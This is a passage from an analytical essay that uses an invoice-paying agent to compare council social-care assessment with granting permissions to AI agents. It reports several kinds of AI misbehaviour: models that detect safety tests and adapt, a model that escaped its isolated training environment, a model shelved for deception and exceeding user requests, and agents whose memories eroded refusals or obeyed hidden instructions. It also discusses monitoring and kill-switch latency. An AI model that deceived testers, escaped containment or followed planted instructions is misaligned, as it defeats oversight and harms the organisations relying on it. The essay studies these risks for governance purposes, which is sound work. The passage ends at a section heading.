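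For AI developers, the main check is an outside assessor, who might also issue certificates of the kind that Feng and colleagues propose. Outside assessment can produce real criticism. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one assessor for several companies should also make assessments more consistent, much as a national test does.

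For the October review, METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. METR got far more access for its November work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. An outsider therefore gets the decision but only some of the reasons, which is less than the 82-year-old woman gets under section 13 of the *Care Act 2014*.

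Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to be a check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR's repeated criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence against the worry about closeness, but not against the point about authority. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A council cannot get rid of the ombudsman in this way, because Parliament gave the ombudsman its powers.

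Varied tests help with the problems that independence doesn't solve. Testers can change details that shouldn't matter, such as names and layouts, keep some cases secret from the developer, and make the test more like real work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. It reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehaviour.

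Monitoring in use at least records what an agent does on real work, but is not a complete answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI report behind the 96% figure, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

Premise 4 is therefore most reasonable for narrow questions with answers that people can check. The council knows what it should have paid on last year's invoices, so it can measure fairly accurately how often the agent gets them right. It can learn much less about whether the agent would ever misuse its access, and more tests of the same kind would not help much. For that risk, the council should rely on limits that hold even if the assessment is wrong. If the payment software blocks any bill over £200 and stops paying after £2,000 a day, even an agent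 that fooled every assessor could lose no more than £2,000 before somebody checks the day's payments.

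## Assessing first or granting access first

A cap of £2,000 a day limits how much the invoice agent can lose, even if nobody has assessed it well. It also makes a long assessment harder to justify, because the finance office already has most of the protection it would be waiting for. Premise 5 is that assessing first is worth the delay, because the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the waiting. Councils have made people wait for assessments for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how much harm waiting does.

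### The queue for care

More than 400,000 people in England are waiting for an assessment, care, a review or a direct payment, according to the *Spring Survey 2026*, which the Association of Directors of Adult Social Services (ADASS) published in July 2026. Assessment doesn't cause all of this waiting, because people waiting for a care worker or a review have normally been assessed already. Councils are also short of money. Four in five overspent their adult social care budgets in 2025/26, by a total of £715 million. In the survey's foreword, ADASS reports that directors are less confident of meeting their legal duties.

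Public Health Scotland reports the wait for an assessment separately from the wait for care. At least 6,826 people were waiting for an assessment on 2 November 2026, according to its *People requiring a social care assessment and care at home services* (2026). At least 2,835 more had been assessed and were waiting for care at home. People in this second group were going without about 23,300 hours of care a week, roughly eight hours each. The true numbers are higher because some councils cannot supply every figure, but on this evidence more people are waiting for an assessment than for the home care that follows it.

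None of these figures show how long people wait. The Local Government Association's *Understanding the management and monitoring of waiting lists in adult social care*, which draws on discussions with more than 80 council staff, found no agreed definition of a waiting list, because councils record the start and end of each step differently. Without consistent dates, nobody can tell whether an assessment is worth the wait. An organisation that approves AI agents could easily avoid this problem by recording when each request arrives and when someone decides on it.

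The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Sandwell Metropolitan Borough Council (25 000 658)* (2026) describes one long wait. Miss E, who has learning disabilities, stopped attending her day centre in November 2022, leaving her mother, Ms D, to care for her without help. The council knew this by July 2023. The ombudsman decided that the council should have begun reviewing Miss E's needs by August, but it took another ten months to start, did not complete the assessment until January 2025 and never wrote a care plan. The ombudsman counted 21 months without care and subtracted three to give a reasonable council time to assess, plan and find a provider, leaving 18.

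The delay also made the assessment harder to do. By the time a social worker took on the case in May 2024, Ms D had little confidence in the council. She missed some meetings, and others went badly. The ombudsman accepted that her behaviour had slowed things down, but attributed some of it to the distress the council had caused. This is a single upheld complaint, so the wait is not typical, but it shows that the problems caused by a delay can grow faster than the delay itself.

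### The people an assessment turns away

Screening people before giving them help can also turn away some who later need much more of it. According to Emma Miller's report for Scotland, 75% of people with the highest needs had previously been screened out because they were "not bad enough".

Miller attributes the figure to Mark Smith, the director of public service reform at Gateshead Council in north-east England, whose work she describes in an appendix. Smith's team looked across housing, social care, policing, criminal justice and health, so the figure is neither Scottish nor specific to social care. Miller gives no number of people, no dates and no definition of "highest needs". Smith (2021), *Experimentation to help people to thrive in Gateshead*, a set of slides about the same programme, does not include the figure. The figure is best treated as an experienced manager's observation.

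Even an accurate 75% would not show that the screening was wrong. Suppose staff screen out 1,000 people, and 40 people in the area later have very high needs. If 30 of those 40 had been screened out, the figure is 75%, but only 3% of the people screened out got that much worse. The other 970 may have managed well. A council needs the second percentage to judge its screening, and can get it only by following up the people it turns away.

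Smith argues that eligibility tests create demand over time, because people's problems grow while they wait to qualify for help. This is plausible, and his evidence about wasted effort is more specific. His team followed eight people who had 350 assessments between them in two years, about one every 17 days each, and their lives were no better at the end. Across the case histories, staff spent about twice as much effort on checking as on helping.

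Gateshead also tried working without eligibility criteria. Miller describes an experiment with 40 families who faced eviction over council tax debts. For six months, a team could do whatever would help the families, as long as it broke no laws and did no harm. 70% of the families ended up with better lives. In the second part of the slides, Smith charts how often public services dealt with people before and after this kind of help. Across all his cases, police involvement fell from 192 instances to 8, and council involvement fell from 197 to 108.

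These are large changes, but neither source describes a comparison group. People often come to such a team at the worst point in their lives, so some would have improved anyway. The team also still learned about each family, though it did this while helping them instead of through a separate assessment beforehand.

An organisation could do the same by giving an agent a trial period of limited, supervised access before the full assessment is complete, and using the results as evidence. The finance office would then see how the invoice agent handles real invoices while IT, legal and audit staff complete their forms.

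### When councils act before assessing

Section 19(3) of the Care Act 2014 lets English councils meet urgent needs before assessing them. The Act's official explanatory notes say that there may not be time for a full assessment first. The council must still carry one out afterwards.

Suppose the 82-year-old woman's husband goes into hospital on a Friday night. The council could send a care worker on Saturday and assess her the following week. Two hours of care a day for a fortnight would cost £700 at £25 an hour, roughly the price of home care in 2021. The council would waste at most that much if she turned out not to need the help, but without it she could fall on the stairs, which could be far worse.

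In the Sandwell case, the ombudsman said that when somebody's needs are urgent, putting some care in place is always more important than completing the paperwork. But the case also shows how acting first can go wrong. While the assessment was still unfinished, the council offered Miss E half a day a week at a day centre, which the ombudsman called wholly inadequate. The council later promised her a care worker for five hours a day, five days a week, then said it could not guarantee the start date because the provider's staff needed training. The provider eventually withdrew. Without a completed assessment or a care plan, nobody had established how much support she needed or what skills her care workers would need.

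*The Care Act*, a factsheet on the process, explains that reablement is meant to help a person regain skills before the council completes its assessment. A woman who has broken her wrist may be unable to dress herself in March but manage easily by May. If the council assessed her only in March, it might arrange long-term care that she would soon not need. During reablement, staff can also watch her dress and cook over several weeks, and they should learn more from this than from an hour's conversation.

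Counting the people who needed no care after reablement would not show how well reablement works, because some would have recovered without help. The Local Government Association lists the impact of preventative and crisis services as a gap in councils' knowledge.

Hospitals and councils also use "discharge to assess". Once a patient no longer needs hospital treatment, staff move her home, or to another place outside the hospital, with short-term support, and assess her long-term needs there. A ward is a poor place to judge how she will cope at home. Older people can also lose strength quickly in hospital, and another patient may need the bed. The Health and Care Act 2022 removed a requirement for English councils to assess certain patients before they left hospital.

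Moving people out of hospital sooner creates problems elsewhere. The Local Government Association notes that social care staff have historically been directed towards hospital discharge and away from preventative work, so someone struggling at home may wait longer for help. Discharge can also leave a relative providing care before anyone has asked whether they can. A fall in the days patients spend in hospital would therefore be weak evidence that the approach works. Better evidence would be how many patients are readmitted, how many end up in long-term care, and how their carers are coping.

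The reasons for acting first apply only partly to AI agents. Unneeded care wastes some money, and the council can stop it next week. A council can stop an agent even faster, by changing an entry on a list, but that does not bring back a payment the agent has already sent. Also, unlike Miss E, an idle agent does not suffer while it waits. The staff who could have used it lose out, as does anyone their work would have helped.

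### A rule for choosing

A simple sum can make the choice clearer. The rule below is only an illustration and does not come from care law or any published permission scheme. An organisation should assess an agent before granting a permission when:

p × d × H > A + D

- p is the chance that the agent will misuse the permission, deliberately or by mistake, if nobody assesses it first.
- d is the share of that misuse which the assessment would prevent.
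- H is the harm that the misuse would do.
- A is the cost of the assessment.
- D is the cost of the delay.

The left side is the average harm that the assessment prevents, and the right side is the cost of the assessment, including the delay. Suppose there is a 2% chance of misuse and the assessment would prevent 60% of it. The assessment costs £2,000 and the delay costs £1,000.

| Harm from misuse (H) | Harm prevented (p × d × H) | Cost (A + D) | Result |
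|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £240 | £3,000 | Trial period |
| £250,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 | Evenly balanced |
| £500,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 | Assess first |

Premise 5 can be true of one of the invoice agent's permissions and false of another. If the payment software stops the agent at £2,000 a day and somebody checks the payments every evening, H is about £2,000. Even if the agent were certain to misuse its permission to make payments, the assessment would prevent only £1,200 of harm, so a trial period is the better choice. But if the agent can change suppliers' bank details, a fraudster who got it to redirect a building firm's payments might take £500,000 before anybody noticed, which would justify assessing first.

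The length of the delay also matters. If £1,000 is the cost of a one-month delay, a ten-month delay like Sandwell's would cost £10,000. The right side of the rule would rise to £12,000, and the rule would no longer favour assessing first, even with £500,000 at stake. Access to the bank details would be just as dangerous as before, so it would make more sense to speed up the assessment than to grant access first.

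A poor assessment has a similar effect. If it prevented only 20% of misuse instead of 60%, the £6,000 benefit would fall to £2,000, less than the £3,000 combined cost of the assessment and the delay. To justify making people wait, an organisation therefore has to show that its assessments prevent enough misuse to outweigh these costs.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares only assessing first and a trial period, so it leaves out the option of refusing the permission. If an assessment would catch nothing, d is zero, and the rule favours a trial however dangerous the agent is. The organisation should therefore first decide whether the permission is worth granting at all. For example, a 2% chance of losing £500,000 is an average loss of £10,000. If the agent would save the finance office only £4,000, the council should leave the job with the clerk.

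The rule also ignores whether harm can be reversed, which is a more serious omission. It works with averages, so it treats a 2% chance of losing £500,000 as equal to a 50% chance of losing £20,000. A council could absorb the smaller loss, but the larger one might force it to close a day centre. Some harms have no sensible price. If the agent emailed the names of people who receive care to the wrong address, no compensation would make that information private again. A delay is usually easier to repair, because the council can still grant the permission next month.

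One answer is to enter a higher figure for H when the harm is permanent, but nobody can say how much higher. A firm limit is easier to apply. The council could rule out any trial period that would expose it, or anyone else, to a loss it could not put right. The agent could still have a trial on drafts, copies of records or small payments, where mistakes would do little harm.

The organisation may also have no idea what p is. It can get round this to some extent by rearranging the rule to find the break-even chance of misuse:

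p = (A + D) ÷ (d × H)

With the figures above, the break-even point is 1% for a harm of £500,000 and 25% for a harm of £20,000. The council only needs to judge whether p is above or below that point. Few people would think an ordinary invoice agent has a one in four chance of misusing a permission, so the £20,000 case is easy. The £500,000 case is hard because, to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, the council would need about 300 test cases in a row without a failure. The cases would have to resemble real work, and the agent would have to behave the same way whether or not it recognised them as a test.

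Developers with a lot of data can make better predictions. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. According to AI Brief (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would not change the decision about the bank details. If the estimate were 2%, the true figure might be 1.3% or 3%, and the assessment would prevent between £4,000 and £9,000 of harm, which is still more than its £3,000 cost. But half of the predictions had larger errors. Past conversations are also weak evidence of how a model will behave with a kind of access that no earlier model had, and they may not include very rare failures.

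Someone outside the finance office should estimate H. The head of finance has to put up with the delay but would not bear most of the harm, so she will probably set H too low and D too high, even if she tries to be fair.

Assessment can itself cause harm. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI models escaped from internal tests in July 2026 and hacked outside companies.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

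OpenAI assesses its models several times and gives them more access between assessments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides this process into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, it must pass a safety review of both the model and the safeguards around it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

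During research, the model works in an isolated environment with no internet connection. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not think alignment training alone can yet prevent harm. If the model passes the first review, staff can use it for their real work, and it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI monitors all of this use and considers what it learns when deciding whether to release the model publicly.

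Staff use is therefore a trial period for public release, but OpenAI also assesses the model before the trial. For example, it tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. This precaution fits the rule, because H depends on what the agent can reach as well as on how many people use it. Although the trial has only a few thousand users, a model that can change OpenAI's own source code could do a great deal of damage with just one.

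OpenAI also requires safeguards earlier as the possible harm rises. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches a "High" level of capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most advanced models. It presents full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal to work towards.

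Some evidence suggests that limited use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI found that a model it had built for long tasks became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. It trained the model to remember them better, added a monitor that can pause a session, and let staff use the model again. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI argued that failures in real use had helped it build better tests. When it replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new controls caught far more of the bad actions. But OpenAI already knew about those situations when it designed the controls, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch failures that nobody has seen yet.

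A trial period also needs somebody who can stop the agent quickly. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a flaw in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Even that might be too slow for the invoice agent, because a bank transfer can go through in less time. The council would do better to hold each large payment for a few hours.

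Supervision of this kind is expensive. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. The rule includes the cost of assessing first but not the cost of supervising a trial, so it makes trials look cheaper than they are. If a clerk had to check every payment for three months, a £2,000 assessment might be cheaper.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was due in October and was expected to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model was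 also willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

Both faults would have undermined a trial period, which produces useful evidence only if the agent stays roughly within its limits and supervisors can find out what it did. If the invoice agent paid bills without being asked and then reported them as drafts, the clerk's records would make the agent look better than it was. A council that finds behaviour like this should stop the trial, even if the sums are small.

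Outsiders cannot apply the rule to OpenAI's decision, because the figures are not public. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He still supported the decision, and compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

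Invented figures can at least illustrate what the decision depends on. Suppose that withholding the model would cost OpenAI £50 million, that a serious misuse would do £10 billion of harm, and that withholding the model would halve the chance of that misuse. Withholding it would then be worth the cost if the chance of misuse were otherwise above 1%, or above 10% if the harm were £1 billion. A company could therefore be right to withhold a model that would probably never do serious harm.

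The shelving shows that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release, even a few weeks before the planned date, but not how often they let a dangerous model through. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the same collection of reactions but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The company therefore decides whether a delay is worth what it loses by waiting, while the public bears much of the risk.

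A developer can also release a model gradually. In June 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Starting with a small group limits the harm while the developer gathers evidence, as with the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot. But gradual release is slow, and early customers may use the model differently from later ones.

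The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would rely much more on public access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that the public be able to use the model for at least 90 days during that wait. He argues that this would help developers improve alignment.

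His proposal would make public use part of the assessment. It works best for faults that are common enough for users to notice and mild enough to correct, and least well for a model that could do permanent damage in its first week. Ninety days of public use could be a worthwhile check if the main risk comes from developers using a flawed model to build its successor. But if the main risk comes from what members of the public might do with the model, or what it might do with their accounts, somebody needs to assess it before the 90 days begin.

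## How long an assessment stays true

A test or a trial only shows how an agent behaved at the time. Premise 6 is that the findings stay true of the agent, or the person, for as long as the council relies on them. This looks like the weakest point of the comparison with care. The 82-year-old woman will probably be much the same next month, but the supplier could replace the invoice agent's model tonight.

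### People whose needs come and go

People's care needs can fluctuate, and English care law allows for this. Under regulation 2(4) of *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, the council must then consider the adult's circumstances over whatever period it thinks necessary to establish their level of need accurately. In a guide to fluctuating needs, SCIE (2015) warns staff not to rely on a "snapshot" and suggests that the person keep a diary of good and bad days. In one example, a person with a mental illness copes for eight months and then gets worse. SCIE recommends looking at the past twelve months, which includes the time before the good spell.

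SCIE's *Practice example* (2015) describes Mr X, an elderly man with multiple sclerosis who lives alone in sheltered housing. Most of the time he walks with a frame, cooks for himself and gets to the shops with some difficulty and his family's help. Two or three times a year he has a severe relapse, in which he cannot sit up or get out of bed and needs round-the-clock care for one to three weeks. His relapses take up two to nine weeks a year, so a social worker who visited on one random day would have at least an 80% chance of seeing him when he can cope.

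The council took four months to assess Mr X and arranged urgent care in the meantime. The assessor also consulted his family, the warden of his building and health staff, because he is not fully aware of the risks when he is at his worst. The council judged his eligibility by the times when his needs are greatest, but did not fix his care at that level. His plan is flexible enough to cover his relapses and the months between them.

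An agent's work can fluctuate too. The finance office may get a rush of unusual bills in March, at the end of the financial year, and a test in a quiet week of August would miss it. The council could treat the agent as it treated Mr X, by basing the permission on the agent's worst month and having the clerk check more payments in March than in August.

Section 27 of the *Care Act 2014* also requires councils to keep care plans under review and to review a plan on reasonable request. If circumstances change in a way that affects the plan, the council must reassess the adult as far as it thinks appropriate and revise the plan. The *Care and support statutory guidance* recommends a light-touch review six to eight weeks after sign-off and says reviews should take place at least every twelve months. It also says that evidence of a relevant change, such as a fall, should prompt an immediate review.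 The Scottish Government's guidance on the *Social Care (Self-directed Support) (Scotland) Act 2013* similarly treats a significant change in needs as a reason for a review.

Some people wait a long time for these reviews, but the law allows for needs to change. It relies on somebody noticing the change and telling the council. The husband would see his wife struggling on the stairs, and under the guidance relatives and neighbours can also ask for a review. An AI agent, however, can change overnight without anyone in the finance office noticing.

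### A new model under an old name

Most organisations that use an AI model don't hold a copy of it. Their software sends requests over the internet to a named model, and the provider decides what runs under that name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for nineteen months while it made ten documented releases. At that rate, a council that used this name and reviewed its agent once a year could have had about six different models between reviews.

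DeepSeek published notes on these releases, so a careful customer could have kept track. It is harder to check that a model is the one its developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with one person scoring them and a second checking the evidence. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. This finding does not show that providers are secretly swapping models.

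A new model released under an existing name also reaches every customer who uses that name. Arthritis gets worse in one person at a time, so a council that misses the change has one outdated care plan. But if a hundred councils use the same invoice agent, a new model could make it start misreading the same supplier's bills in all of them at once. A fault that one council finds probably affects the others, so they could share the work of checking.

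The council can keep the agent as it is, an option no social worker has. All nine providers offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, and five document names that customers can use to stay on one version. Even then, the provider may still change the filters or hidden instructions around the model. Providers also retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed the same model for another 143 days. Fixing the version therefore gives the council time to test a replacement, but it won't keep the agent the same for years.

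### Instructions, tools and memory

The agent can also change while its model stays the same. Suppose the head of finance adds a line to its instructions, asking it to pay promptly so that the council avoids late fees. The agent might then stop passing doubtful bills to the clerk. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends retesting after every change of wording, however small, and after every change of model. If both change at once, testers should try the new model with the old instructions first, so that they can tell which change caused a new error.

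A new tool changes what the agent can damage more than it changes how well the agent reads. A tool that the agent already relies on may also change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set its alarms afterwards. An update makes the scores more accurate, but the alarm system was tuned to the old scores and may get worse, even though nobody has changed it. An update to the software that scans paper bills could make the invoice agent worse in the same way.

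The best experimental evidence concerns changes in an agent's memory. Some agents save notes on past work and read them before new tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save the lessons it drew from them. They did not retrain the model. On a standard test of requests for harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests without the lessons and 54.4% with them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as a reference, refusals rose to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

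The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated customers and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but a supervisor who reviewed this agent five times, at rounds 10 to 50, would have had no warning. The invoice agent could learn a similar lesson if suppliers thanked it for paying early but nobody thanked it for holding a doubtful bill.

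Shao and colleagues wrote misleading memories for 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models of the time followed these memories against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never acted unsafely without any memories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that attacks succeeded much less often once the researchers removed an agent's accumulated memory. So the council could wipe the invoice agent's memory and get back something close to the agent it assessed, but it would lose useful notes on how each supplier lays out its bills.

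Hostile text can make an assessment unreliable even if the agent hasn't changed. An agent may handle 5,000 ordinary invoices correctly and then obey an instruction hidden in the next one. Shao and colleagues ran a related experiment in which six models read popular software projects where the researchers had planted malicious code. The best model refused to turn the code into a tool in only 7.28% of cases, although a direct instruction to check for danger raised this to 69.0%. These were 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. But an error rate measured on ordinary invoices would still not show how an agent responds to one with hidden instructions.

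### Which findings survive

A change may make only part of the assessment out of date. The table shows how each change would probably affect the council's findings on need, capability and risk.

| Change | Findings that probably still hold | Findings to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | What the job needs, and the harm from a wrong payment | Error rate, and whether the agent keeps to its instructions |
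| New instructions | What the job needs, and the harm from a wrong payment | Error rate, especially on doubtful bills |
| New tool | Error rate on existing work | What the job needs, and the harm the agent could do |
| New memories | What the job needs, and the harm from a wrong payment | Error rate, and how the agent treats suppliers it remembers |
| Hostile text in a bill | Error rate on honest bills | Whether the agent obeys hidden instructions |

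Findings about the job and the money last longer than findings about the agent. Updating the agent doesn't change how hard it is to recover a payment sent to the wrong account. Limits in the payment software last longest, since a £200 cap works the same way whichever model sends the request. The council should therefore record each finding separately, with a note of what it depends on. If an assessment concluded only "suitable for small payments", nobody could tell which part of it had gone out of date.

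The *Care and support statutory guidance* takes the same approach to people. A reassessment should build on what the council already knows rather than start again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, likewise recommends working out what each change affects and retesting those parts, with a fuller evaluation if the machine's core behaviour or physical powers change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. When a provider releases a new model version, the organisation suspends the agent, discards the old record of its normal behaviour and reinstates it only after new tests. The rule has no exceptions for agents in the top two tiers.

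Suspension is reasonable for the invoice agent because the clerk can approve payments in the meantime. If releases came every two months and each retest took a week, the agent would be suspended about an eighth of the time. Suspension would be a worse rule for an agent whose work nobody else could take over.

*RADE* (2026) offers a simple first check on an update. Testers give the old and new versions the same requests and count how often they choose a different type of outcome:

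D = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

If the council runs 200 old invoices through both versions, and on six of them one version pays while the other asks the clerk, D is 3%. The new version may be right all six times, but the clerk only has to look at those six invoices instead of all 200. D would miss a new version that pays the same bills but gets the amounts wrong, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

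There is some evidence that screening updates helps. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a screening system on 24 faulty updates and 18 harmless ones. The screening stopped 18 of the faulty updates and accepted all the harmless ones, while a system without screening let everything through. With so few cases, the true catch rate for faults of this kind could be anywhere from about 53% to 90%, and the researchers chose the kinds of fault themselves.

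### Permissions that a task turns out to need

The agent's job may change even if the agent does not. Suppose a builder's bill arrives with no matching order because the work was an emergency repair under an old contract. To check the bill, the agent needs a file in the contracts folder, which it cannot open. Nobody assessing the agent in March could have known it would need this file.

The council could give the agent the whole folder in advance, but that would expose hundreds of contracts to handle a few odd bills. It could refuse and leave the clerk to deal with the bill. Or it could plan for the exception, as SCIE recommends for people whose needs fluctuate. SCIE's guide describes Ms S, who also has multiple sclerosis and whose plan lets her save up direct payments for a month of 24-hour care. Relapses used to put her in hospital, but she has not been back in the three years since she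 got this arrangement.

The equivalent for the agent would be a permission that stays unused until a particular event. When a bill has no matching order, the agent could ask to read one named contract, the clerk could approve the request, and the access could end when the bill is settled. The clerk's approval matters because a fraudster could write a bill that leads the agent to request a file he wants.

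*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), similarly argues that human involvement at fixed checkpoints suits stable work, while uncertain work needs a person to step in when something unexpected comes up. Most of the invoice agent's work is stable, so it could have fixed permissions for ordinary bills and a way to ask for help with the rest.

### Evidence that fits the agent's present state

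Continuous authorization means that software keeps deciding what an agent may do as the agent works, rather than only at the start. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a version that ties authority to evidence. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to the present situation. A test report on last month's model may be genuine, but it no longer applies once the supplier has installed a new model. Any authority that depended on the report then shrinks to what the remaining evidence supports. New tests can restore it, but only up to a limit set by the person in charge.

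An agent's authority can shrink even if the agent hasn't changed. In the paper's main example, testers have evaluated a trading agent on the assumption that markets are fairly calm. When a market crashes, that evidence no longer applies, so the software might reduce the size of the agent's trades, require human approval or limit the agent to making recommendations.

The scheme also covers decisions that are waiting to take effect. An agent's limits may shrink after the software has approved and queued a trade but before the trade goes out. Each approval therefore carries a version number, and the last software to handle the trade before it reaches the market rejects any approval with an old number. The finance office has the same gap between approving a payment and sending it. If a supplier reports at noon that its email was hacked, the payments the agent queued that morning need a new decision.

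The tests of this scheme used scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker, so they show that the software can follow its own rules, but not that the rules prevent losses. The scheme also depends on someone listing what each piece of evidence assumes. If nobody wrote down that the invoice tests assumed familiar layouts, the agent would keep the same authority when a supplier changed its layout.

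### A score for readiness

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, reduce the agent's condition to a single number. At regular intervals, software gives the agent a score from 0 to 1 for each of trust, stability and the risk of its current situation, and combines them:

g = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Suppose the invoice agent scores 0.9 for trust, 0.8 for stability and 0.3 for risk. Its readiness, g, is 0.45 + 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.63. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scale into levels of authority from 0 to 5, and 0.63 falls in level 3. If the agent becomes erratic and its stability drops to 0.2, g is 0.45 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.45, which is level 2. Any drop in g of more than 0.10 between two readings reduces the agent's authority at once, and here g has dropped by 0.18. To return to level 3, the agent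 needs three readings in a row of at least 0.55.

Shihab and colleagues tested the policy on 100 simulated histories, each with a decline lasting 20 intervals. They compared it with a policy that required three readings in a row to move the agent down as well as up. The table shows the average number of those 20 intervals in which the agent had more authority than its score justified.

| How the decline arrived | Readiness policy | Three readings to move either way |
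|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 |

The readiness policy works much better for a sudden decline than for a gradual one. If the invoice agent's stability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, its readiness goes from 0.63 to 0.54 and then to 0.45. Neither drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3, and it would stay there however far a slow decline went. Agents decline in both ways. The refund agent's safety collapsed within ten rounds, but Shao and colleagues also found that models that kept retraining themselves gradually became less safe. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a rule based on how low the score is as well as how fast it falls, but have not tested one.

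The policy's reliance on past levels also means that two agents in the same condition can have different powers. In one example, two agents both score 0.536, but one is at level 0 and the other at level 3 because their histories differ. Because the formula adds and subtracts, high trust can also make up for high risk. At maximum risk, an agent with perfect trust and stability still scores 0.6, which is level 3. An organisation that used the formula for payments would need a separate limit on risk, for the same reason that Shi and colleagues take the highest of their scores instead of the average.

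The simulation used no real agents. The trust and stability scores were random numbers, the levels did not correspond to actual permissions, and the researchers chose the weights without calibrating them. The hardest part for a council would be measuring trust and stability, because the clerk's corrections are a reliable guide only while she still reads the drafts.

### Expiry dates

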